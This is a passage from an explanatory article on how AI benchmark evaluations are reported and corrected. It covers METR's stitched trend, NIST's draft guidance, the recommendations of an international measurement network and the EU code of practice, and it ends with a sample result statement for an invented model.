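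METR dealt with the missing models by drawing a "stitched" trend, which uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new ones for later models. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both the old and stitched trends. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both trends use the same values for the three oldest models, which limits how much the long-term trend can change. The doubling time since 2023, which doesn't use those models, became shorter. METR marked the old estimates on its chart and said that it couldn't compare growth rates on the two suites over the whole period.

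An evaluator can reduce this problem by running older models on new tasks before developers withdraw the models. METR did this with an early version of GPT-4 and with o1-preview, although it had to use its old harness. Continuing to test a few open-weight models is also useful, since anyone with a copy can run them years later. These reference models should range from weak to strong. METR's revision lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, so an adjustment based on a single reference model would have been wrong for most other models.

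### What current guidance asks evaluators to disclose

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, and took comments until 31 March. The international guidance from July still links to this draft.

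In its draft, NIST asks evaluators to document their settings, quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for each task as well as the total. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University researchers who commented on each of the draft's practices also want reports to show how much results on each task vary between runs, and they object to treating a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably.

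Publishing results for each task would make many corrections easier, because outsiders could drop a task that turns out to be broken and rescore the model. Maintainers of private benchmarks could still publish results under anonymous task numbers, though outsiders would then find it harder to link a result to a known fault.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep complete logs of the tested model and any model that grades it, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. They should also record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all relevant settings. If a model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its verdicts. The network also recommends reporting standard errors or confidence intervals and investigating large differences from developers' published scores.

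The list of things to record leaves out crashed runs and omitted tasks, though someone with the complete logs could count them. The network also puts tests of agents outside its main scope, so it says little about memory limits or scaffolds, although it says many of the same practices apply. Its advice for debugging an evaluation is to document any problem, consider repeating the affected part and record any fix. It doesn't explain how to correct a number that people have already quoted.

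The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a broader standard. It requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the same guidance. An evaluator could meet the reproducibility requirement by giving others enough detail to repeat a test, without telling readers that an earlier score was wrong.

### A model result statement

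A short statement next to the score can cover most of these gaps. The one below is for an invented model and benchmark.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Result | The model passed 64.0% of attempts (1,254 of 1,960). The 95% confidence interval, from resampling tasks, is 59.7% to 68.3%. |
| Model | Model X, release of 1 March 2026, at high reasoning effort, through the developer's own service. |
| Test version | Benchmark Y, version 2.1.1. The code for the harness and scaffold is public. |
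| Task count | 392 of 400 tasks, with five attempts at each. |
| Exclusions | Eight tasks need internet access, which we block. We chose them before testing any model and list them by name. |
| Error rate | 49 runs (2.5%) ended in an infrastructure error. |
| Retries | 31 of those runs lost contact with the model's servers. We repeated each once, and all finished. The other 18 exceeded the memory limit and count as failures. |
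| Caps | 10 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model processes. 59 runs (3.0%) reached the cap, and raising it from 5 million added 1.1 points. No run reached the eight-hour time limit. |
| Grader checks | On all 392 tasks, the reference solution passes and an empty submission fails. We read 100 random passes and 100 random failures, and found two unearned passes and three spurious failures. We did not adjust the score for these. |
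| Correction history | We first published 61.2% on 12 March 2026, using version 2.1.0. On 2 April we fixed a grader that rejected correctly rounded answers, regraded the saved answers of all nine models and changed this score to 64.0%. The ranking stayed the same, and the old results are still online. |

A reader can use this statement to estimate how wrong the score might be. Depending on how the model would have done on the eight omitted tasks, its score on the full set would be between 62.7% and 64.7%. The memory crashes lowered the score by at most 0.9 points, the figure if all 18 runs would otherwise have passed. If the samples are typical, the 1,960 runs include about 25 unearned passes and 21 spurious failures, which nearly cancel out, though samples of 100 are too small to be sure of that.

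The correction history also helps readers interpret other evaluators' scores. Anyone who used version 2.1.0 probably had the same faulty grader, so their scores need regrading before being compared with this one, even though only the last digit of the version number changed.
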